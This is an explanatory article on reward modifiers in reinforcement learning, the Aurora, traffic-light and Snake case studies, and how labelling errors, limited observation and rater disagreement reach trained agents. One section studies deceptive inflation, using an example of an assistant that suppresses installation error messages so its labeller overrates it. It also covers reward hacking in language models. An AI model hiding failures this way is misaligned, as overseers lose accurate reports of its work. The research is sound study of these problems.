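# Labels of desirable and undesirable behaviour in reward modification: who supplies them and how their errors reach the trained agent

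## How a reward modifier turns labels into penalties

A reward modifier is a rule that lowers a software agent's reward during training whenever a classifier marks the agent's action as undesirable. The classifier is based on labels, which mark recorded examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable. Carmel and Katz (2023) introduced the method in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* and tried it on a network controller, a set of traffic lights and a video game. They presented the work at a software-engineering conference in July 2024 as *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software*.

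Developers of language models also train them on judgements of behaviour. In all these cases, the trained agent depends on a labeller, which may be a person, a scripted rule, an automatic test or another AI model, and labellers make mistakes. The effect of a mistake on the agent depends on how the training process uses the labels.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without telling it which action was right. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent's direct control, then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A state-action pair is a state the agent observed together with the action it took there.

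The agent's learned rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. Because the agent maximises the return rather than the next reward, an action that lowers the reward now can still be the best one if it leads to better states. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, so engineers can watch what the agent does but can't easily tell why.

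Everything the agent learns about its task comes through the reward, so much depends on the formula that produces it. Aurora, an internet congestion controller, is a good example and the first of Carmel and Katz's case studies. A congestion controller decides how fast a computer should send packets of data into a network whose free capacity keeps changing. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced Aurora, gives its reward as

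$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss}$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the proportion of sent packets that nobody acknowledged. The action is a single number that nudges the sending rate up or down. In the version that *Fair-Aurora* (2026) retrains to share bandwidth with other senders, one step can raise the rate by at most 2.5%, and the steps down are about as small.

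That reward formula is sensible, and Aurora performs well on it. But earlier verification work had found that Aurora sometimes cut its sending rate when the network had plenty of room, and sometimes raised it on a link that was already congested. A needless cut lowers the reward only slightly. For example, if a link carries 200 packets per second at a latency of 50 milliseconds with no loss, the reward is 2,000 − 50 = 1,950. If the agent makes the largest possible cut and throughput falls in step with it, to about 195 packets per second, the reward drops to roughly 1,900. The agent loses about 2.5% on that step and can make it up later. This example is calculated from the two published formulas, not measured. As Carmel and Katz point out, several quite different policies can reach similarly high rewards, so a high reward does not rule out undesirable behaviour.

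### From recorded behaviour to a decision tree

The method starts with an agent already trained on the ordinary reward. Engineers record traces, which log the agent's states and actions, and an expert labels the state-action pairs. The expert doesn't have to explain a label or find the cause of the behaviour. In Aurora's case, the expert can simply mark a log entry as undesirable if it shows low latency, no lost packets and a cut in the sending rate.

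The labelled pairs don't cover everything the agent may meet in training, so the next step is to generalise from them by supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes examples with known labels and produces a function that labels new ones. Carmel and Katz use a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions. Each question tests one property of the pair, and the answer determines either the next question or the final label. They could have used a neural network, but they chose trees because a person can follow the questions from top to bottom and see which properties determine the label.

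The tree only helps if its tests mean something to the reader, so they are built from a grammar, a set of rules that are each a function of one or more features of the state. The user picks rules that suit the system, and the tree can split on their results. Aurora's input covers the ten most recent time steps, with the oldest entry dropped as each new one arrives. The grammar for such a sliding window contains single values, differences between nearby entries, the signs of those differences, averages over neighbouring entries, and the chosen action. For Aurora, these rules yield 70 features. All of them except the action come from the sending ratio, the number of packets sent divided by the number received. Latency is part of Aurora's input, but the tree cannot split on it.

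The other two systems needed somewhat different grammars. For the traffic lights, Carmel and Katz computed values, differences and averages for each lane, and left out features that were unlikely to matter, such as those about road far from the junction. The video game has no sliding window, and its input describes directions (where the apple is, where the obstacles are, which way the snake is heading). The useful rule therefore checks whether two of these descriptions agree for a given direction, for example whether there is both an apple and an obstacle to the right.

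An expert then reads the tree, partly to diagnose problems, since a path through it may show in general terms what went wrong in the individual cases. This is also the only stage at which the method provides for corrections. The expert can change the tree if the labels were inaccurate or the recorded pairs missed relevant situations. Carmel and Katz found this manageable when the tree was about five questions deep. The trees they trained in full were between 8 and 10 questions deep, so for the traffic lights and the game they read the upper layers first.

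### The penalty

Now the agent trains again, with one addition to the loop. At each step the program hands the state and the action to the tree. If the tree returns "desirable", the reward stays as it is. If it returns "undesirable", the program changes the reward $r$ by means of the modifier $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \begin{cases} \alpha \, r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ r / \alpha & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

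The two cases are there because multiplying a negative reward by a fraction would bring it closer to zero and so make the bad action more attractive. Dividing makes it worse, as intended. With α = 0.1 the rule does the following:

| Reward from the environment | After a "desirable" verdict | After an "undesirable" verdict | Size of the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | +10 | +1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
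| −1 | −1 | −10 | 9 |

A modifier of 1 leaves the reward unchanged, and smaller values give larger penalties. At α = 0.5, the needless cut on the 200-packet link would reduce the agent's reward by about 950 points, in addition to the roughly 50 it loses anyway. So even a mild modifier can make a small flaw the main consideration at that step.

The table also shows that the size of the penalty depends on the environment's reward, not on how bad the behaviour was. An undesirable action with zero reward receives no penalty. A flagged action with a positive reward keeps some of it, so it can still earn more reward than an unflagged alternative. The scaling is also asymmetric, since at α = 0.1 a positive reward can lose at most nine tenths of its value, while a negative one grows tenfold in magnitude.

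The zero case makes no difference in the video game, where every reward in the published schedule is positive or negative. It would matter a great deal where the reward comes only at the end, as in the theorem-proving task of *RLVP* (2026), which gives a single +1 when the proof is complete. A multiplier would have no effect on the earlier steps. Carmel and Katz call their choice of function "quite arbitrary" and note that an added term would fit into the same code. Reward reshaping, the family of techniques to which the method belongs, usually adds a term. The training program replaces $r_t$ with $r_t + f_t$, where $f_t$ comes from somebody's outside knowledge of the task.

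Multiplying does have the advantage of keeping the original reward as the agent's goal. *RLVP* offers some evidence that this is important. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, ended up with zero task success in every training run, each started from a different random seed. An agent can avoid all penalties by not acting, and without a reward for finishing it has no reason to do anything else. *RLVP* also recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for doing the required thing, because learning was slower and less stable without one. Carmel and Katz's method has no such credit. The pairs labelled desirable help set the tree's boundary, but a "desirable" verdict during training adds nothing to the reward.

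In the published pseudocode, the loop picks a new action, computes the reward for the previous action, and passes that reward and the new action to the modifier. If the code were followed literally, the tree would classify the new action but the modifier would penalise the reward for the previous one. According to the surrounding text, the penalty applies to the behaviour the tree has just detected, and the experiments presumably worked that way.

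The user still has to choose α. Smaller values generally reduce undesirable behaviour, but a very small one can interfere with learning the task. Carmel and Katz recommend training several agents with different modifiers and keeping the one with the best reward. They see the ability to trade performance against good conduct as an advantage over most safe reinforcement learning methods, which try to enforce a hard constraint that may be impossible to satisfy.

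### The three case studies

In the Aurora study, the undesirable behaviour was the one described above, needlessly lowering the sending rate under nearly perfect network conditions. The second system, Traffic Control, operates the lights at a junction with eight lanes. Each lane is divided into ten road segments, and the input is 80 yes-or-no flags showing which segments contain cars. The action is one of four patterns of green lights. The undesirable behaviour was giving the green light to empty lanes while cars filled the two segments nearest the junction in another lane. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples without hitting a wall or the snake's own tail. The reward is +10 for an apple, +1 for moving closer to it, −1 for moving away and −100 for dying. Carmel and Katz had noticed that the snake would head for the apple and then suddenly turn away, with no obstacle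 nearby.

For each system, the researchers took state-action pairs from recorded behaviour, labelled them by a written criterion, and fitted a tree to the labelled pairs. They then trained new agents at several values of the modifier α, with α = 1 as the unmodified baseline.

| | Aurora | Traffic Control | Snake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour labelled undesirable | Cutting the sending rate in near-perfect conditions | Green light for empty lanes while others are jammed | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby |
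| Undesirable pairs (approx.) | 11,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Desirable pairs (approx.) | 11,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| Modifier values | Nine, from 1 down to 0.01 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 |
| Models per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in the undesirable ratio | about 60% | about 89.4% | about 93% |
| Effect on reward | Generally higher with small modifiers | Higher | About 1.5% lower |
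| Extra training time | Up to 38% | About 11% per episode | About 1% |

The undesirable ratio is the number of undesirable actions divided by the number of all actions. In all three systems it fell as the modifier got smaller, as one would expect if the penalty was discouraging those actions. Much of the undesirable behaviour remained in Aurora, and Carmel and Katz suggest that this is because it was so common in the original agent. They report that it barely occurred any more in Traffic Control and Snake. The main drawback was extra computing time, because the program has to consult the tree at every step. Traffic Control agents with low modifiers also needed about 30 to 40 more training iterations to converge.

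The loss of reward in Snake is the only sign that the modification hurts performance, and it's a weak one. Later in the paper, Carmel and Katz compare their agents with VIPER, an existing method that extracts a decision tree from a trained network and uses it in place of the network to select actions. They fixed the modifier at 0.1, averaged over four Snake models and ran 100 games. This time the modified agent earned slightly more reward than both VIPER and the original agent. With only four models per setting, the earlier 1.5% loss and this slight gain probably show no clear effect on reward. In Traffic Control, VIPER matched or slightly beat the modified agent on reward, and both did better than the original. The modified agent had the lowest undesirable ratio in both systems.

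The method worked as intended on three quite different tasks, with few runs per setting but large effects. The reward figures call for caution, though, because in each task the labelled behaviour already lowered the agent's score, so the penalty reinforced the original reward. A needless cut lowers Aurora's throughput, a green light for an empty lane holds up traffic, and turning away from the apple loses the snake a point. Carmel and Katz themselves find the higher reward in Traffic Control unsurprising for this reason. Where the undesirable behaviour earns a high reward, as it does for an agent that gains from some harm the reward leaves out, we should expect a steeper trade-off than these experiments found.

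### Why labels, and what comes to rest on them

An engineer who can state exactly what the agent must not do doesn't need labels, because they can base the penalty directly on that rule. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used this approach with Aurora, an agent that could keep raising its sending rate until other users of the same link had too little bandwidth. To correct this, the engineers specified fairness constraints themselves.

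Carmel and Katz argue for labels because such rules are often too hard to write. Most techniques for safe reinforcement learning, they argue, assume that the undesirable behaviour is known and easy to specify by hand, but engineers may find it hard to say what causes it. Writing a better reward can be difficult too. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which comes out of work on agents for video games, observes that a good reward function gets harder to design as the desired behaviour gets more complex. Recognising a bad action in a log is much easier. People can often do that reliably for behaviour they couldn't define, and the tree is then used to define it.

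The three case studies don't really test this argument, because the written criteria behind their labels were already definitions of a sort. But the approach is clearly appealing, and versions of it have spread well beyond small control problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains language models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and adds penalties for bad habits as training goes on. A penalty for "pre-emptive insight attribution" starts at step 5 of the counselling run, and one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" starts at step 10 of the writing run. Nobody has a formula for either habit, so a judge decides which outputs show it. Judge passes on held-out prompts are also the evidence that the behaviour became rarer.

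This convenience makes the method dependent on the labels. In Carmel and Katz's pipeline, the fitting step scores a tree by how well it agrees with the labels, and the training loop then uses only the tree. The undesirable ratio at the end counts actions that meet the same description of undesirable behaviour from which the labels came. The 93% fall in Snake is therefore a fall in behaviour that fits this description, and it doesn't show whether the description picks out the right behaviour. Once retraining begins, no step in the loop compares a label with the harm it stands for.

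Reading the tree comes closest to such a comparison, since an expert may notice a path that makes no sense. However, the expert can only compare the tree with their own idea of bad behaviour, which is likely to be the idea that produced the labels. Carmel and Katz planned a double-blind trial of both the labelling and the reading of trees as future work. The task reward can also help reveal wrong labels: if the penalty falls on useful actions, the agent's score should fall, and an engineer comparing modifier values would see it. This works only for mistakes that affect the original reward. People use labels largely because the reward leaves out some harm, and for that kind of harm a wrong label could go through every stage unnoticed and still produce a lower undesirable ratio at an unchanged reward, as a successful modification would.

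## What it means for a behaviour label to be correct

Carmel and Katz let an expert change the decision tree if the original labels were inaccurate, but to call a label inaccurate one needs an idea of what it should match. Take a turn away from the apple in Snake. It may seem a plain fact that the turn was undesirable, yet the label is correct only if four things are true:

- The fault lies in this action in this state, and not in a longer sequence of actions.
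- The labeller could see what made the action bad.
- The verdict matches the standard the labeller meant to apply.
- That standard is the right one.

A label can fail on any one of these points alone, and the fix depends on which one. Careful labellers make fewer slips, for example, but even they won't see an error message that the agent has hidden.

### A bad step or a bad sequence

An action can be bad because of what it does at once or because of what it leads to. The next reward measures only the immediate effect. To measure everything that follows, reinforcement learning uses the action value:

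$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

The action value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Two labellers can give opposite labels to the same action and both be right if one judges its immediate effect and the other its action value. The action value also depends on $\pi$, which retraining changes, so a label based on it may be right for the agent that produced the log and wrong for the agent that trains on it.

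Suppose the snake has grown long enough to close off a corner of the board with its body, and the apple lies two squares ahead, just inside that corner. If the snake goes straight on, it gains 1 point for moving closer and 10 for eating the apple, but then it runs out of room and loses 100, for a total of −89. If it turns aside and comes back once its tail has cleared the corner, it loses a point for each step away and gains one for each step back, so it still has 11 points when it eats the apple, and it survives. (Both totals ignore discounting.) Yet turning aside fits Carmel and Katz's description of undesirable behaviour, because no obstacle was near the snake's head.

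None of the twelve yes-or-no flags in the agent's input gives the distance to the apple, the length of the snake or the layout of its body. A sensible detour and a pointless turn can therefore be the same state-action pair, and the tree has to give them the same label. No single label is correct for such a pair, because the action is bad in only a proportion of cases. That proportion is probably close to 100% when the snake is short, and it should fall as the snake grows.

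Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, avoided most of this difficulty by narrowing the task. A person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions, and the catastrophes were all "locally avoidable", meaning that the player could still escape them by changing course at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which the agent could avoid by moving up just in time. Losing a point often can't be avoided at the last moment, and the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Labelling that error would require a good understanding of the game, whereas the overseers in the experiment only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent.

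This restriction makes single-step labels much safer, but it leaves out a lot of harm. Saunders and colleagues point out that only some catastrophes in driving are locally avoidable. Even a locally avoidable "catastrophe" can be a good move in the long run. In Space Invaders, they forbade the agent to shoot its own defensive barriers, although a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. Their agent did not appear to use this strategy, so the ban did not hurt its performance, but it might have hurt a stronger agent's.

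Some experimental evidence from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from logged data, suggests that single steps can be the wrong unit to label. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies to imitate logged behaviour on nine simulated locomotion and navigation tasks, each with a limit on unsafe steps. Giving safer steps more weight in training often failed, even when the weights were calculated from exact safety values. On each of the five locomotion tasks, at least one of the two exact measures led to a policy that exceeded the limit, by as much as 235 against a limit of 20. When they instead kept only the trajectories that were truly within the limit and imitated those whole, the policy stayed within it on eight of the nine tasks.

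On the same five locomotion tasks, weights from a *learned* safety value did keep the policy within budget. The learned value had attributed each violation partly to neighbouring states, and Haroon and Fleming conclude that this spread carried essential information, which fits the idea that the steps before a violation matter too. On one navigation task, five of eleven ways of weighting single transitions also met the budget, though by a thinner margin than whole-trajectory selection.

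Haroon and Fleming explain that safe behaviour often consists of an avoidance manoeuvre several steps long, which the weighting breaks up. They also prove that weighting must fail in a simple corridor, where the agent chooses between a safe and a risky action at every step and must never take the risky one. Suppose an always-safe expert produced 20% of the logs, and a policy that picks the safe action 70% of the time produced the rest. Then 76% of the logged actions at each step are safe. A policy that copies these frequencies gets through ten steps without a risky action only about 6% of the time, although more than a fifth of ten-step logs are entirely safe. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones, the policy picks the safe action about 98.4% of the time, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a risky action is still less than one in a million. Copying only the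 entirely safe trajectories produces a policy that never takes the risky action, however long the corridor.

For reward modifiers, the study supports the case for longer units only by analogy. In the corridor, every risky step is bad in itself, and a single-step label would identify it correctly. The failure comes from the limited weight. More importantly, the whole study concerns offline cloning, which copies the actions in a log. An agent that trains on a modified reward maximises its return, which includes later penalties, so those penalties count against the actions that led to them.

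If people can judge only whole sequences, someone still has to turn their verdicts into penalties for single steps. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, do this with a learned estimator. They give the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane. This may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed price for each second off-lane would often be wrong. But a person can still accept or reject the drive as a whole. From such verdicts, a neural network learns to predict the probability that a trajectory has not yet broken the unknown limit, as a product with one factor per step:

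$$P(\text{no violation in steps } 0 \text{ to } T) = p_0 \times p_1 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the predicted probability falls from 0.95 after step 19 to 0.38 after step 20, step 20 has a factor of 0.38/0.95 = 0.4. The penalty for a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which is about 0.92 for step 20. A step that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 gets a penalty of about 0.01. Training adjusts the factors until their products fit the verdicts. A step that is common in accepted trajectories ends up with a small penalty, even if it also occurs in a rejected one.

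The method kept the average cost under the limit on all twelve simulated tasks without giving the agent access to either. In most of the experiments, the simulator issued a verdict every 5 or 20 steps rather than once at the end, which made it easier to identify the actions at fault. Low and colleagues also assume that later actions can't undo a violation, which excludes cases where a quick correction makes up for a mistake.

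The learned penalties are not correct labels for individual steps, and Low and colleagues describe them as surrogates rather than recovered true costs. In their benchmarks, a trajectory breaks the limit when it has accumulated too many unsafe steps, and the penalty tends to peak near the step where the total crosses the limit, although that step is no worse than the unsafe steps before it. The method also might not find the early error that loses a point in Pong, because each factor concerns whether a violation has happened yet, not whether it has become inevitable. The penalties may still be good enough for training, but an expert who used them to find where the agent went wrong could easily blame the wrong step.

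### What the labeller could see

A person watching Snake can see more than the agent, because the whole board is on the screen. But people who judge AI assistants often see only a summary or a log of the web pages the assistant reads and the commands it runs.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train language models on people's comparisons of behaviour. The standard theory assumes that the person sees everything. Lang and colleagues assume instead that the person sees only observations $O(s)$ of a state sequence $s$, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which sequence $s'$ really took place. The person then judges by the return as it looks from there:

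$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

Here $G$ is the true return. The person in this model has the right values and weighs the possibilities sensibly, and is limited only by what they can't see.

One of the paper's examples is an assistant that has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. If the labeller reads the log and finds no mention of CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it or it failed and hid the error. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and the labeller thinks there's a 25% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure.

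| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA works | A success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, error visible | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −1.5 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −1.5 |

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. A normal attempt is then worth 3 on average, and the labeller values it correctly. An attempt that hides any errors is worth 2 on average, but the labeller values it at 4.25, so training favours the assistant that hides its errors. With these values, silence would look worse to the labeller than an honest error message only if the labeller put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

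Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where a policy looks better because it makes the labeller overestimate it more than they would the best policy. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. In one of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the labeller is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to print a long log that the labeller would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy favoured by training is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not optimal by the measure used in training, then the favoured policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

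In this situation the labeller's errors are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the behaviour has a certain feature, in this case a silent log. Adding labellers doesn't help if they all read the same log. The labels also get worse as training continues, because the agent moves towards the behaviour that people misjudge.

Even when we know what the labeller believes, we sometimes can't correct for it, because the feedback lacks the necessary information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the labeller thinks both equally likely. Then their verdicts will be the same if each kind of success has a value of 10, or if an honest success has a value of 0 and one with hidden errors has a value of 20, because the average is 10 in each case. No amount of this feedback would be enough to distinguish the two sets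 of values, and the second rewards an assistant for switching the error messages off. In a small test with a simulated labeller, an algorithm that knew the labeller's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory implied that the feedback was not enough to determine the answer.

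### Mistakes, disagreements and wrong standards

Even when the labeller sees everything relevant and judges the right stretch of behaviour, a label can be wrong in different senses. A mistake is a label that the labeller would retract on a second look, for example after clicking the wrong button or misreading a log. Two labellers disagree when they apply different standards, each correctly, and neither would retract their label. Labellers can also all apply the same standard correctly when the standard itself is wrong.

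Carmel and Katz's traffic lights can illustrate a shared wrong standard. By their criterion, it is undesirable to give empty lanes a green light while another lane is jammed. Suppose that pedestrians at one junction cross during exactly that phase, but the agent's 80 flags describe only cars. Labellers who apply the criterion would all label the phase undesirable, and would do so again if asked. Anyone who thinks pedestrians should be able to cross would call that label a false alarm, meaning that desirable behaviour was labelled undesirable.

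Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances. Under that definition, a label can be wrong because the overseer wasn't paying attention, but not because the overseer has the wrong standard. This is reasonable in an Atari game, where nobody else has a stake in the outcome. It works less well when the behaviour affects people other than the overseer.

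People disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot's answers are safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups (three age groups crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most rating projects use three to five raters per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 verdicts on each conversation. About 60% of all verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

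A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the majority of the raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The 30% is about 105 conversations, which are misses by the majority (undesirable behaviour labelled desirable) if the experts' standard is right, and false alarms by the experts if the majority's standard is right. The data don't show which standard is right. Disagreement would probably be less common for ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose these for their difficulty.

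The evidence on differences between groups is harder to interpret. By a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These figures measure agreement within each group and don't show whether the groups objected to different things. Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues that bears more directly on standards, which found that toxicity ratings from African American and LGBTQ raters differed to a statistically significant degree from those of raters who belonged to neither group.

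None of this shows how much of the gap is sincere disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate it from rater error, poor task design and unsuitable conversations. Even their quality check can mistake disagreement for error. They removed raters who worked suspiciously fast, which is a fair sign of carelessness, but also some who had given every conversation the same label. Most of the second group were probably not paying attention. But someone might honestly believe that a chatbot's words are never unsafe, and the check would discard that person's labels as mistakes.

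### What majority voting does

Developers often handle conflicting labels by taking the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on why the labels conflict. The table gives a simple calculation for three cases. In the first row, all labellers share the right standard, but each independently makes a mistake 20% of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but 30% of the population holds a stricter standard than the rest, and the two standards give different labels for the behaviour in question. In the third, everyone holds the same wrong standard, which gives the wrong label for the behaviour.

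| | 1 labeller | 3 labellers | 5 labellers | 101 labellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the majority label is a mistake | 20% | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Chance that the majority label follows the stricter standard | 30% | 22% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| Chance that the majority label is wrong because all share a wrong standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Voting works well against independent mistakes. Five labellers cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%, and a large panel practically removes it.

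When labellers disagree about the standard, the numbers are much the same but mean something different. A panel of five will follow the stricter standard about 16% of the time, depending on who happens to be on it. This looks like noise in the finished dataset, because similar behaviour gets different labels. A panel of 101 makes the labels consistent by outvoting the minority. If the stricter standard is the right one, perhaps because the minority are the people whom the behaviour harms, the larger panel has produced worse labels that look more reliable.

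Voting cannot correct a wrong standard that all the labellers share or an error that none of them can see. In both cases the labellers agree completely, so there is no disagreement to reveal the problem. High agreement is good evidence that a label is free of random slips, but very weak evidence that it is right.

### One written standard, or the disagreement itself

One way to deal with conflicting standards is to write down a single standard and have all labellers apply it. A reward modifier needs one answer at each step, because it can't both apply and withhold a penalty. People can also check labels against a written standard, which helps them tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. Outsiders can read the standard, object to it and ask for a change, which is difficult when it exists only in the habits of a few hundred raters. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed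 values in their model, partly on the grounds that a written policy, constitution or specification sometimes guides the evaluator's choices.

Labels are most useful where nobody can write the standard out in full, as with the car that leaves its lane. Any written standard for such cases will leave some judgements to labellers, who will apply their own standards. When people disagree about values, a written standard determines which side the training will follow without resolving the disagreement, and the people who wrote it may be the wrong people to decide. In DICES, the experts who issued the reference labels belonged to the group that writes the raters' guidelines.

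Aroyo and colleagues prefer to keep raters' disagreements in the data. They argue that treating safety as if it had a single true answer hides real differences between people, and that developers shouldn't automatically see those differences as bias to remove. Their dataset therefore records each rater's verdict with the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, so developers can check whether a label depends on who gave it or try a different rule for combining verdicts. Some evidence suggests that the extra detail also helps classifiers. Aroyo and colleagues describe a system by Davani and colleagues that models each rater separately and did better on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

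The training program has to turn the labellers' verdicts into a number. The obvious method is to scale the penalty by the share of labellers who object. Suppose an action has a reward of +10 and a modifier of 0.1, which would normally reduce the reward to 1. If 40% of labellers object, the scaled penalty leaves a reward of 6.4. This result matches neither group's view, since the objectors want the behaviour gone and the others see nothing wrong with it. The method also gives a careless click the same weight as a considered objection. The number of judgements required is another problem. Carmel and Katz used about 22,000 labelled pairs for Aurora, and collecting 104 verdicts on each would take nearly 2.3 million judgements.

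A written standard seems better for training a reward modifier, provided that developers also keep the individual votes. They can use the votes to recompute a majority or apply a revised standard, but they can't recover the votes from a single final label. If everyone involved shares a mistaken standard, developers won't be able to detect the error from either the document or the votes. They will need evidence from outside the labelling process, such as records of actual harm or the views of affected people who weren't asked to label anything.

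## Who supplies the labels and how often they are wrong

Measuring a labeller's error rate requires judging the same behaviour again by a more reliable method, which developers often lack. Where researchers have made this comparison, the share of wrong labels has ranged from almost none to well over half.

### Experts and engineers

Carmel and Katz describe their labeller as a human expert. An expert knows what the system is for and can recognise a fault that nobody anticipated, but labelling can take a lot of expert time. Traffic Control used about 96,000 labelled pairs, which would take one person about 133 hours at five seconds per pair.

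Probably nobody labelled the pairs by hand. For Aurora, Carmel and Katz used a criterion with a numerical cut-off. They looked for traces with very low latency and a sending ratio below 1.2 in all ten entries of the agent's input, and treated a cut in the sending rate under those conditions as undesirable. They don't explain whether a person or a script applied their criteria, but the finished trees suggest a script. The full Snake tree matches the labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on desirable and undesirable pairs) of 99.92%. The tree has 211 nodes for about 21,500 pairs, so it is far too small to memorise individual labelling errors. If a person had mislabelled 1% of the pairs at random, the balanced accuracy would have been 99% or lower, so the labels almost certainly came from a fixed rule.

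A rule applies the same test every time, so its errors are systematic. The Aurora cut-off could both condemn sensible cuts in the sending rate and miss needless ones. Since the ratio compares packets sent with packets received, a value just under 1.2 means that about one packet in six hasn't arrived. Some of those packets may still be on their way, but if the link is dropping them, it is sensible to send more slowly, and the label "undesirable" is wrong. The latency condition doesn't rule this out, because a router with little room for a queue drops the excess packets without delaying the others much. The rule can miss needless cuts because it labels a cut "undesirable" only if all ten entries are below 1.2. A single disturbance nine steps ago is therefore enough to make a cut "desirable", even if the network has been clear since.

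Carmel and Katz didn't check the labels against a second judgement, so we don't know how often either error occurred. They left to future work a double-blind trial that could have measured how far independent experts agree. Whoever chose the figure 1.2 made a single judgement that helped to determine all the Aurora labels.

### Simulators in place of people

Research on safe reinforcement learning often avoids the problem of label errors by using simulated tasks as benchmarks. Each task comes with a cost function, a program that has access to the full state of the simulation and penalises the agent for unsafe steps, such as moving too fast or touching an obstacle. The function takes little compute to run, and its labels can't be wrong within the benchmark, where "unsafe" means whatever the function penalises.

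Haroon and Fleming's method calls for a labeller who compares short clips and judges whether some episodes went over budget. As they say, the benchmark's cost function does both jobs in their experiments, which keeps labeller error out of the results. Low and colleagues likewise derived their accept-or-reject labels from the true cost. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, designed a method that learns from a human or automatic evaluator, but simulated the evaluator with a script that had access to the true cost function. They acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend experiments with real people. The main results of all three papers therefore show what an algorithm can learn from correct labels.

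Two of the papers also tested artificial errors. Low and colleagues flipped up to 20% of their labels at random. Haroon and Fleming simulated noisy comparisons, including some from a labeller who errs more often when two clips are nearly equally safe. That second kind of error is more realistic, but neither kind resembles the errors of a person who overlooks the same thing every time.

Even a perfect evaluator's verdicts can produce wrong labels if the training program applies them to more than the evaluator judged. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, the evaluator watches a whole trajectory, the program divides it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They chose this criterion because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe states or an overall impression. The program then gives each step the label of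 its segment. Every unsafe step gets the right label, but if a segment of 100 steps contains one unsafe step, the other 99 are wrongly labelled unsafe.

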